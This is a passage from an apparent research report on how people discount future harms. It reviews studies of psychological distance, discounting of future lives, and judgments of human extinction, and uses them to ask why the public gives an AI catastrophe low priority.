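Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* that the general meaning of an event should influence people more when the event is distant, and its incidental details more when it is close. Their theory therefore does not always predict that a nearer event is more worrying. Distance need not make AGI less frightening to someone who fears the general idea that humanity could end, but it should for someone who is frightened mainly by imagining particular scenes.

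A harm can also become more vivid to people without their expecting it any sooner. Loewenstein describes American schools that strapped students into a wheeled chair, let it run down a ramp at five miles an hour and stopped it abruptly, to show them how violent even a slow car crash is. This gave the students no reason to expect a crash sooner. A film about an AI takeover could similarly make the harm more vivid to someone who still expects AGI in 2060.

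A large replication casts doubt on the theory's basic claim. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people, 2,941 of whom took part in the test of distance in time. Those 2,941 considered everyday actions in the near or distant future and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. The theory predicts more abstract choices for the distant future, but participants made only slightly more, averaging 9.41 out of 19 for the distant future and 9.09 for the near future.

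That difference is 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in Liberman and Trope's original experiment (1998). When the researchers excluded people who had failed a comprehension check, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In a separate question, however, participants rated the distant date as feeling much further away than the near one, by 0.98 standard deviations. So a nearer date can make an event feel much closer while hardly changing how concretely people think about it.

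The idea that people associate the future with abstraction may still be partly right. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found that people sorted words faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract words and words about the present shared a key with concrete words. The researchers found little sign of a similar link for the past, although the past is also distant. The replication by Calderon and colleagues did not measure worry or decisions, which distance might affect in some other way, but it weakens the suggestion that an earlier date for AGI would worry people by making catastrophe easier to picture.

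### Climate change as a comparison

Climate change is the closest real-world parallel to an AI catastrophe that researchers have studied in depth. Both could cause very large harms, and many campaigners have assumed that people neglect climate change because it seems remote. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) describes how it can seem more remote when images show harm to faraway animals that most viewers have never encountered.

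Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined the assumption in a nationally representative British survey, published in 2012. People who felt that climate change was closer to them were generally more concerned about it, which is consistent with premise 3. But people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more willing to act, even though those effects would harm other people far away.

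The correlation between closeness and concern could arise partly because worry makes climate change feel closer, since people who already worry about it may be more likely to notice floods. Worry could likewise affect when people expect AGI. The feeling of closeness also combines place, time, likelihood and who is affected, so the result does not isolate the effect of an earlier date.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a later and more sceptical review, found that most people in opinion polls already see climate change as happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer do not reliably lead to more action.

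This is evidence about action, not worry. Someone may be frightened by climate change and still drive to work because there is no bus. Present bias could also keep worried people from acting, since the burden of acting is immediate and the benefit comes later. The review by van Valkengoed and colleagues and the British survey could therefore both be right, if people who feel that climate change is close tend to be more concerned but their concern often doesn't change what they do.

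Climate change also differs from AGI because its effects arrive gradually and have no single date that could move from 2060 to 2030. Messages about how close it is usually describe local floods or heatwaves, so they change both how near the harm feels and what people know about it. Menon and Zhang's experiment on automation isolated timing better because it varied only the year, but its texts barely changed what people expected.

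If most people already see climate change as close, messages about its nearness can persuade few others. The same could apply to the half of Americans who in 2025 already expected expert-level AI within two years. Telling them it will arrive next year would shorten their expected wait by only a year. Under the hyperbolic formula with *k* at 0.1, that would raise the weight they give to any resulting harm by about 9%.

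## How people weigh future lives against present ones

An AI catastrophe would harm other people as well as the person worrying about it, and a late one would harm people who have not been born yet. Economists have asked members of the public how many lives saved in the future are worth one life saved today. Most people would choose a programme that saves some lives now over one that saves twice as many in 25 years. When researchers ask the question in other ways, most people treat present and future lives as equal. Many who choose to save lives now do so because they expect later changes, such as medical progress, not because they think a later death matters less.

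### One life today or six in 25 years

The question of how to weigh future lives against present ones first mattered to American regulators. Banning asbestos prevents cancers that would appear decades after people breathe in the fibres. The US Environmental Protection Agency discounted the future costs of its asbestos ban but gave every life saved the same weight, no matter when it would be saved. A federal appeals court overturned the rules in October 1991, partly because of this mismatch, according to *Discounting Human Lives*, an article from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future.

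For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 US households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. Around 2,600 of them answered questions about saving lives now or in the future. In a typical version, the interviewer said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acted. Respondents chose between Program A, which would save 100 lives now, and Program B, which would save 200 lives in 25 years. The programs cost the same, and there was money for only one. The interviewer then changed the number of lives that Program B would save and asked again.

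Households heard different numbers, so the researchers could estimate the point at which half the public would choose each programme. The table shows this median for each delay.

| Delay | Where | Future lives equal to one life today | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | United States | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | United States | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington area | 11 | 4.8% |
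| 100 years | Maryland | 45 | 3.8% |

Under exponential discounting, six lives in 25 years equal one life today if

(1 + r)^25 = 6, so r = 6^(1/25) − 1 = 0.074,

or 7.4% a year. (Cropper and colleagues use a continuous version of this formula, which gives slightly lower rates for short delays.) At a steady 7.4%, people would have wanted 6^4, or 1,296, lives in 100 years for each life today. The median respondent wanted only 45. As with money, the annual rate falls as the delay grows, and statistical tests ruled out a single constant rate.

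Many people's answers were far from the median. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 4,000 in 25 years, 38% chose the 100, and 47% chose 100 now over 7,000 in 100 years. In the national survey, 12% of those asked about a ten-year delay said they would never choose the later programme, however many lives it saved. At the other extreme, about 10% of respondents preferred to save lives in the future even when that meant saving fewer.

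Older respondents discounted future lives more steeply. So did parents with children under 18 at home, but only when the delay was 25 years or more. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want programmes that protect their children while they are still children, as most will be in five or ten years but not in 25. These patterns suggest some self-interest. Yet the 40% of respondents in the national survey who said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families were no more likely than the others to choose the programme that saved lives now.

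If the medians applied to AI, the date of a catastrophe would be fairly important. Interpolating between the rows of the table, people in 2026 would give a death in 2030 about four times as much weight as a death in 2060, compared with 2.4 times at a steady discount rate of 3% a year. But the respondents were thinking about a few hundred or a few thousand deaths from pollution, in a country that would otherwise carry on as before.

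As the researchers admit, telephone interviews of 12 to 15 minutes are also a poor way to learn what people think about such hard choices. People who answered the questions about lives first had discount rates about 20% lower than people who first chose between sums of lottery winnings. The money questions may have put the second group in the habit of treating later outcomes as worse.

### Sweden, and delays of up to 900 years

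Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson found even steeper discounting in Sweden. They asked 850 people to choose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives in future generations. They estimated discount rates of 25% a year over 20 years, 12% over 50 years and 8% over 100 years. At 25% a year, saving one life today is worth the same as saving about 87 lives in 20 years, while the median Maryland respondent equated one life today with six in 25 years.

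The wording may explain part of this gap. Asking people to choose between "your generation" and later ones may encourage them to side with their own group, while Cropper and colleagues mentioned only dates. The studies also differed in country and estimation method. But people in both countries discounted future lives, and the annual rate fell as the delay grew.

In three experiments with delays of up to 900 years, Chapman (2001), in *Time preferences for the very long term*, tried to separate the effect of delay from the effect of belonging to another generation. Discount rates were lower for delays of 30 to 900 years than for delays of 1 to 30 years. But when the delay was the same, people discounted outcomes for future generations about as much as outcomes for the present one. Rates were also similar for saving lives, improving health and gaining money, and for life-saving programmes that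 helped people close to the participant and those that helped more distant people.

Chapman concluded that only the length of the delay matters. If so, people may habitually value anything less the later it comes, and may do the same with lives without thinking much about who would die. Cropper and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Over five years, the median respondent discounted money at 20% a year and lives at about 17%, and people who always chose to take $10,000 immediately also discounted lives more steeply than others.

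The tendency to discount future lives might have less influence on fear of a catastrophe. The survey questions were about saving lives, which is a gain, and Hardisty and Weber found that people discount gains more steeply than losses when it comes to money and health. Someone who would save one person today rather than five in 25 years might still think five deaths in 25 years are worse than one death today.

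### What people said when asked why

Cropper and colleagues ended two of their surveys by asking the people who had chosen to save lives now in both questions to explain their choices in their own words.

| Main reason for always saving lives now | Delays of 5 and 10 years | Delays of 25 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will provide ways to save people in the future | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| One should live day by day | 21.2% | 31.7% |
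| The future is uncertain | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Solve the problem now | 9.7% | – |
| The life saved may be one's own, or a relative's | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Saving lives now means more lives in the future | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| The programme saves more lives | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Other | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Don't know | 6.5% | 2.9% |

Several of these reasons are compatible with valuing all lives equally. Suppose a woman thinks that a death in 25 years is exactly as bad as a death today. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that a new cancer treatment will save the future victims anyway, and a one-in-four chance that some later government will cancel Program B before it has saved anyone. She would then expect Program B to make the difference for

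200 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 90 people,

which is fewer than the 100 that Program A saves now. She chooses Program A, and an economist who takes the question at face value concludes that she discounts future lives.

The interviewer had told her that Program B *will* save 200 lives, so strictly she should have ignored her doubts. But nobody can promise what a government programme will achieve in 25 years, and people probably keep that in mind when they answer a survey. Cropper and colleagues accept that respondents who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question. They add that these respondents might instead have meant that future generations should look after themselves.

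Such doubts can explain the median answer more easily than the extreme ones. A person who values lives equally would treat six lives in 25 years as equal to one today only if she thought that just one in six of the promised lives depended on the programme. She would prefer 100 lives now to 4,000 in 25 years only if she thought that fewer than one in 40 did. It seems unlikely that 38% of people had such a low figure in mind. Many of them probably followed a simple rule, such as dealing with today's problems first, and paid little attention to the numbers.

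Of the people in the Washington area who always chose the later programme, half wanted to make the future better, and 29% pointed out that the programme saved more lives. Some who chose it even when it saved fewer lives said they had a responsibility to later generations. They may also have felt that too little was being done for those generations. If so, they were correcting an imbalance rather than valuing a future life more than a present one.

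### Asking the question differently

In *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future*, Johannesson and Johansson (1997) surveyed about 1,700 people by telephone on how they trade off present and future lives. One group compared 100 lives today with some number of future lives, and the other compared 100 future lives with some number of lives today. Reversing the question had a major effect on the estimated exchange rate. It would not have mattered if people had a fixed rate. For example, a person who considers six future lives equal to one today should accept 600 future lives in exchange for 100 present ones, and about 17 present lives in exchange for 100 future ones.

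In a study of 401 people published in 2003, Shane Frederick asked about present and future lives in several formats. He found that the apparent discount rate depended heavily on the format, because each one brings some considerations to mind and not others. In many formats, people showed no preference for the present generation.

*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Frederick asked registered voters and students to choose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The second would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Eighty percent chose the second programme.

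People with the discount rates that Cropper and colleagues found should have chosen the first. If the later generations come 25 and 50 years from now, the median answers from the earlier surveys value the second programme at

100 + 100/6 + 100/11 = 126 present lives,

compared with 300 for the first. Only 20% of Frederick's respondents chose the programme that this arithmetic favours.

Their answers do not show a discount rate of exactly zero either. Someone who weighted every life equally would be indifferent between the programmes, since both save 300 people. The large majority for an even split suggests that people also care about fairness between generations. This concern could hide moderate discounting, because a person might value later lives somewhat less and still think it wrong to give later generations nothing.

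In another of Frederick's formats, people compared a single death from pollution next year with one in 100 years. Most considered the two equally bad. This question is the most direct because both deaths are stated as certain, so people need not consider whether a programme might fail or new technology might prevent the later death. But "all lives are equal" is also a more obviously respectable answer here than in the other formats, so some people may have answered as they thought they should.

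Graham and colleagues used a similar approach with nearly 10,000 adults from a random sample of British households. Respondents chose among three policies that divided benefits differently among their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Some policies saved lives, and others prevented floods from wrecking homes and businesses. In both cases, most people preferred policies that helped later generations at least as much as their own.

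| Question | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Save 100 lives now, or 200 in 25 years (Cropper and colleagues) | Save 100 now (68%) |
| Save 300 lives in your generation, or 100 in each of three (Frederick) | 100 in each (80%) |
| One death next year compared with one in 100 years (Frederick) | Equally bad (most people) |
| Three policies with different benefits for each generation (Graham and colleagues) | At least as much for later generations (most people) |

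The British sample is larger and more representative than the others, but its question is biased in the opposite direction from Cropper's. The phrase "your grandchildren's generation" makes respondents think of particular children they love or hope to have, while "people in 25 years" does not. The children's generation is also largely alive already. The British result therefore shows that many people want to protect the next two generations, but it is weaker evidence of how they value strangers who will live in 2126.

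All these surveys used hypothetical choices. In *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024) registered an experiment with real consequences, in which people decide how many meals for the homeless and how much clean water a donor will provide now or in twenty years. They also planned to compare these decisions with choices people make for themselves. Real donations would give participants a reason to answer carefully, although they could still doubt that the meals would arrive in twenty years.

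### Moral concern and empathy for people in the future

Psychologists have recently asked how much moral standing people give to future generations, rather than how many future lives they consider equal to one present life. Moral standing here means how much a group's interests count when deciding what is right. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of 1,652 people recruited through Prolific, in which participants gave future generations less moral standing than people alive today.

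We can't infer from a lower rating how many future lives someone would trade for a present one. Someone could rate their concern at 90 out of 100 for present people and 75 for future people, and still refuse to let two people die in 2060 to save one today. But the ratings do suggest that the preference for the present isn't just a result of asking people to choose between government programmes.

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, studied feelings rather than moral judgments. In four experiments with 4,698 people, participants felt less empathy for another person's future suffering than for present suffering. This finding is the most closely related to worry in this literature, because worry is also a feeling. A person may believe that a death in 2060 is as bad as one in 2030 and still find the later death less upsetting.

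Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) list four reasons why people give future generations less moral worth: they find it hard to imagine the distant future, they feel little affinity with people who are remote from them, they are unsure what the future will be like, and they hesitate to put future wellbeing ahead of present needs. Someone who hesitates in this way may think that everyone's life counts equally but that a hungry child today has the more urgent claim.

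People also differ a good deal in how much they care about future generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a way to identify people who are impartial between generations, expressing as much concern for distant ones as for nearer ones. These people tended to endorse altruism and utilitarianism, and to care more about how others would remember them and about their own futures. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *A future beyond ourselves*, similarly found that people who think more about their own future feel more responsibility for future generations.

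The positive link between planning for oneself and concern for others suggests that some people are more inclined to think ahead, whether about their own future or other people's. Such people might worry about an AI catastrophe in 2060 almost as much as about one in 2030. Their worry would then depend less on when they expect AGI. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that getting people to think about their own retirement would make them care more about people in the next century.

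Concern for the future may also affect behaviour. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) cite preliminary evidence that people whose "moral circle" (the beings whose interests they think matter) includes distant future beings are more generous towards the future.

### Whether a later death matters less

Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether people *should* give less weight to future lives. Their debate helps separate the reasons that the surveys mix together, though it does not show what the public thinks.

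The mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed a formula in 1928 that economists still use, and with which Mogensen (2019), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, begins his discussion. In its usual form it is

discount rate = δ + ηg.

Here *g* is the rate at which consumption per person grows, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight of later wellbeing just because it is later. If consumption grows at 2% a year and η is 1.5, money should be discounted at 3% even when δ is zero, because people in 2060 will be richer and an extra dollar will help them less.

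That reason does not apply to lives. A woman who is twice as rich as her grandmother benefits less from an extra dollar, but she loses no less by dying at thirty. Apart from uncertainty, the case for giving her death less weight therefore depends on δ. Ramsey thought δ should be zero and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen argued against δ in a 1992 essay. Applied to deaths, their core argument is as follows.

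1. A death is bad because of what it takes from the person who dies and from those close to them.
2. The date of a death does not by itself change how much they lose.
3. The other reasons for caring less about later deaths, such as doubt that they will happen, merely tend to go along with delay, and we can allow for each of them separately.
4. So delay alone is no reason to give a death less weight.

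In an earlier book, Parfit had rejected the idea that an event matters less, morally, by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, quote an example from Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two critics of discounting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now matter less than one death today. The arithmetic is correct because 1.05^500 is about 39 billion, so a billion deaths would weigh about as much as 0.03 of a present death.

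Some defenders of discounting reply that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice. Far more people may live in the future than live now, so giving them all equal weight could oblige everyone alive today to live at subsistence level for their benefit. But this is a reason to limit sacrifice rather than to give future lives less weight. A father who gives to charity can stop before he impoverishes his own family without believing that the strangers he could still have helped matter less. Sunstein and Rowell likewise argue that we should work out directly what present people owe future people instead of settling it by choosing a discount rate.

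Another defence of discounting future lives concerns the timing of spending. Suppose that saving a life always costs $1 million and that invested money grows by 5% a year. An agency with $10 million could save ten lives now, 10.5 if it waited a year, and more if it waited longer. If it discounted money but not lives, it would therefore keep putting off every programme and never save anyone. This is a real problem for budget officials, but it depends on money growing and gives no reason to think that a death in 2060 is less bad for the person who dies.

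One might also defend δ on democratic grounds, because the public seems to want it. Cropper and colleagues found it "comforting" that ordinary people appeared to agree with government economists about discounting lives. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen co-founded, explains why this argument works better within one life than between generations. Respecting a man's preference for a pleasure this year over a larger one in 2030 is a way of respecting him, but if he prefers saving one person today to saving two in 2060, those two also have preferences and cannot be surveyed.

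A more serious reply appeals to partiality. Most people think that a mother may save her own child before a stranger's, even if the two lives have the same value impartially considered. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen considers whether a generation may similarly favour the people closest to it, which he calls discounting for kinship. Because ties between generations weaken with time, this would give people less weight the later they lived, much as a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) does.

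Parfit had objected to this idea. He accepted that people may give some priority to their own children, but thought that special ties do not excuse seriously harming strangers. He also thought that such a discount should level off, because even complete strangers deserve some weight, whereas exponential discounting shrinks their weight towards zero. Mogensen responds to Parfit and points out further limits of the idea, but argues that these limits largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole, as with climate change. Decisions about how fast to develop AGI might be another case, though he does not discuss them.

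Sunstein and Rowell support Parfit's point about harm with an example. If people today planted a bomb set to explode in two centuries, nobody would call removing it charity towards the future. Most of the surveys asked which people to rescue, and people may feel freer to favour their own generation when choosing whom to rescue than when choosing whom to endanger. People who see an AI catastrophe as a danger the present generation is creating might therefore discount its later victims less than the surveys suggest.

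### Which answers express pure time preference

*Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) makes two distinctions that help to sort the public's answers. It separates pure time preference, which means valuing an outcome less only because it comes later, from the belief that a later outcome will do less good. It also separates discounting one's own future from discounting the lives of other people.

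Few of the reasons people gave Cropper and colleagues express pure time preference. People who expected technology to save future victims, or doubted that a programme would work, were judging how much good the programme would do. Those who wanted to save themselves or a relative were showing self-interest or partiality. The remaining reasons, "one should live day by day" and "solve the problem now", made up 31% of the reasons for the shorter delays and 32% for the longer ones. Adding everyone who gave another reason or none raises those shares to 53% and 42%. These percentages cover only people who chose to save lives now both times, so the share of the whole public with a pure time preference for lives was smaller.

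This is only a rough estimate, because people may not know why they chose as they did. "Technology will save them" sounds better than "I don't care much about them", and someone may think of it only after the interviewer asks for a reason. Frederick's question about single deaths removes most of the other reasons in advance, and most people who answered it saw no difference between a death next year and one a century from now. Both kinds of evidence suggest that most people do not think a death is less bad because it happens later.

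Respondents' partiality towards people close to them does not explain the answers well either. It should have made them discount more steeply when the beneficiaries were strangers, but Chapman found similar rates for close and distant people. Thinking about their own descendants seems to have made the British respondents more generous towards the future.

The ratio "six lives in 25 years for one today" therefore does not measure the weight people give to later victims of an AI catastrophe. The delays that matter most for AGI are also shorter than a lifetime. Graham and colleagues point out that most people alive today can expect to be alive in 2050. A catastrophe in 2030 would have many of the same victims as one in 2060, so someone who moves her expected date from 2060 to 2030 is mostly not replacing future victims with present ones.

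The reasons people gave could still affect how much they worry. One of the most common was that technology would make it possible to save people in the future. Someone who applies this reasoning to AI may be calm about a catastrophe in 2060 because she assumes engineers will have learned to control AI by then. If she comes to expect AGI in 2030, she loses much of that reassurance. She would worry more because the catastrophe now seems more likely, as the rational reading of the argument predicts, even if she gives a death in 2060 the same weight as one in 2030.

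## How people judge human extinction, and whether discounting explains the low priority of AI catastrophe

Unlike the losses in surveys about saving lives, human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from being born afterwards. Most people consider extinction very bad, but few give much weight to the lost future unless a researcher mentions it. This neglect of future people does not explain why so few people rank AI catastrophe among the top threats, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would mostly kill people who are already alive.

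### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best outcome and extinction the worst. Parfit asks which is greater, the difference between peace and the 99% war or the difference between the 99% war and extinction. He thought most people would choose the first, and that they would be badly wrong.

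If only deaths count, most people are right. In a world of 8 billion, the war that kills 99% of people kills 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors adds 80 million. But the survivors could rebuild. Parfit points out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction might prevent almost all of human history.

He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The second group, who care little about the total amount of happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret that humanity's greatest achievements never happened.

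A person can reject Parfit's view without discounting the future. She may believe that people are harmed by dying but not by never existing. On that belief, extinction does not harm the later generations it prevents, however soon they would have lived. Discounting, by contrast, concerns the deaths of people who will exist.

### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Participants also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

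The researchers then gave 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's comparison. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last were asked whether the difference was greater between nobody and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

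Each participant read one of five versions. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80% of its population. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

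| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to a very good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was therefore right about most people. Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures in the basic version to people's strong feelings for the victims, which draw attention to immediate death and suffering. This would explain why more people considered the loss of the whole species when the victims were zebras. The sterility result supports this explanation in Britain, but the smaller increase among Americans was not statistically significant.

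Among 196 Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% did when survival led to a very good future. But only two thirds of the students who read the basic version ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and the 37% leaves out the rest. The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This view may have led them to work on the problem, or they may have learned it from others in the field.

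### Neglecting future people and discounting them

None of these versions varied when the catastrophe would happen, so the experiment did not measure discounting directly. Discounting could still explain the majority's answer. In a world of 8 billion, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad must therefore value the lost future at more than 4.8 billion present lives, the difference between those two death tolls.

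There are about 130 million births a year. If births would otherwise continue at that rate, and each life that never begins counts as much as a death, then at a discount rate of *r* the lost future is worth

130 million / r present lives.

That comes to 4.3 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year and 6.5 billion at 2%. A person who discounts at 3% should side with the majority, and one who discounts at 2% should side with Parfit.

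However, reminding participants that humanity could have a long future raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. This suggests that many people had not thought about the future at all, since those who had already considered later generations and discounted them would have had little reason to answer differently. But some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, because it put "the long-term consequences" in bold type.

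Half the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad even after the reminder. They may discount later lives or doubt that a life that never begins is a loss. Schubert and colleagues asked in the preliminary study whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people can value a very distant future when asked about it. Participants preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. This preference would be hard to explain if people discounted the future exponentially, because even at 1% a year, all 300,000 years would be worth only about as much as 100 years without discounting.

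### Extinction compared with healthcare and poverty

In a later series of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how much priority people give to preventing extinction from any cause. They surveyed 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 people in China in 2023. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others considered it neither good nor bad.

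The American participants also thought society should do much more to reduce the risk of human extinction. The median participant guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on this and thought it should spend 11%. 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, preventing extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue.

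The results also depend on how researchers ask about priorities. Participants in the preliminary study by Schubert and colleagues on average considered it more important to fund work to prevent extinction than to fund other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. Two of Coleman and colleagues' experiments in early 2023 used a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction). The control group averaged +0.54 in one and −0.68 in the other.

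### Near dates and low priority

AI presents a similar puzzle. Many Americans expect expert-level AI within a few years, and many are concerned that AI might end the human race. Yet few people name AI when pollsters ask for the most likely causes of extinction or the country's biggest problem.

AI's low ranking is puzzling partly because it comes from comparing answers to different kinds of question. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Voters can agree with that without ranking AI above anything else. Also, the people who expect AGI soon may not be the ones who fear it. Even allowing for this, AI ranks surprisingly low.

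### Discounting of future lives

If discounting explained the low ranking of AI catastrophe, other dangers whose worst effects are decades away should rank low too. But British adults named climate change far more often than AI as a likely cause of extinction, although most people also see climate change as already happening.

The size of the harm is a bigger problem for the discounting explanation. Suppose a man expects AGI in 2028 and a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people in 2033. At the steep discount rates that Cropper and colleagues found, a death seven years away would count about 40% as much as a death today. The catastrophe would still be equivalent to more than 3 billion deaths today, far more than any war or pandemic in history has caused.

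Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe in 2033 would be people alive today, including the man and his family. If he ignored future generations, he would overlook an additional loss, but the catastrophe still could not seem minor to him. Discounting would matter more for someone who expects a catastrophe in 2150, because almost all the victims would be people not yet born.

### A low chance of catastrophe

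People may give AI catastrophe low priority because they think it is unlikely even if AGI arrives. If so, people who think it more likely should rank it higher, and changing people's estimates should change their priorities.

Coleman and colleagues' results on extinction from any cause partly support this. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, but their median threshold for making prevention society's highest priority was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In both countries, most people's estimates were below their own thresholds.

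Even people who believe their own 5% estimate need not put extinction first. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die this century means 400 million expected deaths, or about 5 million a year. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so someone who counts only people alive today could reasonably consider healthcare more important.

But Coleman and colleagues' two experiments found no effect on priorities. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which was meant to make the scale of extinction clearer. This lowered the median chance of extinction they thought necessary to make it the highest priority from 20% to 9.5%. But on the seven-point priority scale, they averaged only 0.10 points higher than the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference.

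That result is weaker than it looks, because the exercise only reduced the share of people whose estimates fell short of their own threshold from 75% to 63%. If 12% of participants had each moved one point on the priority scale, the average would have risen by 0.12 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. One example involved preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group, but the two groups' priorities were almost identical. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed.

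People may also not believe the percentages they give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, respondents gave far lower estimates of the chance of extinction from AI in the "1 in X" format than in percentages. Anyone whose real view is closer to the lower estimates has a simple reason to treat AI as a low priority.

### A long gap between AGI and disaster

Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and a catastrophe in 2128. She might think that machines will take generations to gain enough power, or that people will control them until a later generation becomes careless. She would then have little reason to fear for her own life, and discounting future lives could lead her to give the catastrophe low priority.

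Existing surveys give little idea of how common this view is. About half the respondents in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll expected superhuman AI within five years, which doesn't suggest that people think AI is many decades from surpassing humans. They may still expect many decades to pass between that point and a disaster.

Schubert and colleagues cite two surveys, published in 2006 and 2009, in which a slight majority of respondents did not expect humanity to go extinct and most of the rest thought extinction was at least 500 years away. These surveys covered extinction from any cause, so they do not show how long people think humanity would survive after AGI.

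People surveyed more recently expect the end of the world much sooner. About a third of 1,409 Americans expected it within their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common*, a study led by the psychologist Matthew Billet. But "the end of the world" can mean a religious event as well as extinction, and UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that people differ over whether to fear or welcome it. People who would welcome the end have no reason to want governments to prevent it.

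### Dates that people do not firmly believe

A person who tells a pollster that AGI will arrive in 2028 may not believe it strongly enough for it to affect her other views. If this explains why people give AI catastrophe low priority, those who give the same early date when asked again a month later should rank it higher than those whose answers change, at least among people who think AGI is dangerous.

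No published survey seems to have checked this, but the large differences between question formats make it plausible. In the study of beliefs about the end of the world, those beliefs predicted how Americans perceived economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks, and whether they supported extreme action against them. This suggests that an established belief about a coming catastrophe can be linked to a person's other views.

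For some people, the end of the world is part of a religion they have practised for years, so they have probably thought about it more than about AGI. UC Irvine, where Billet now works, reports that people's attitudes to emerging technologies are related to when they think the world will end, who they think controls its end, and what they expect to come after it. These are correlations, so an anxious or religious outlook could influence both people's beliefs about the end of the world and their attitudes to technology.

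### Competition with other worries

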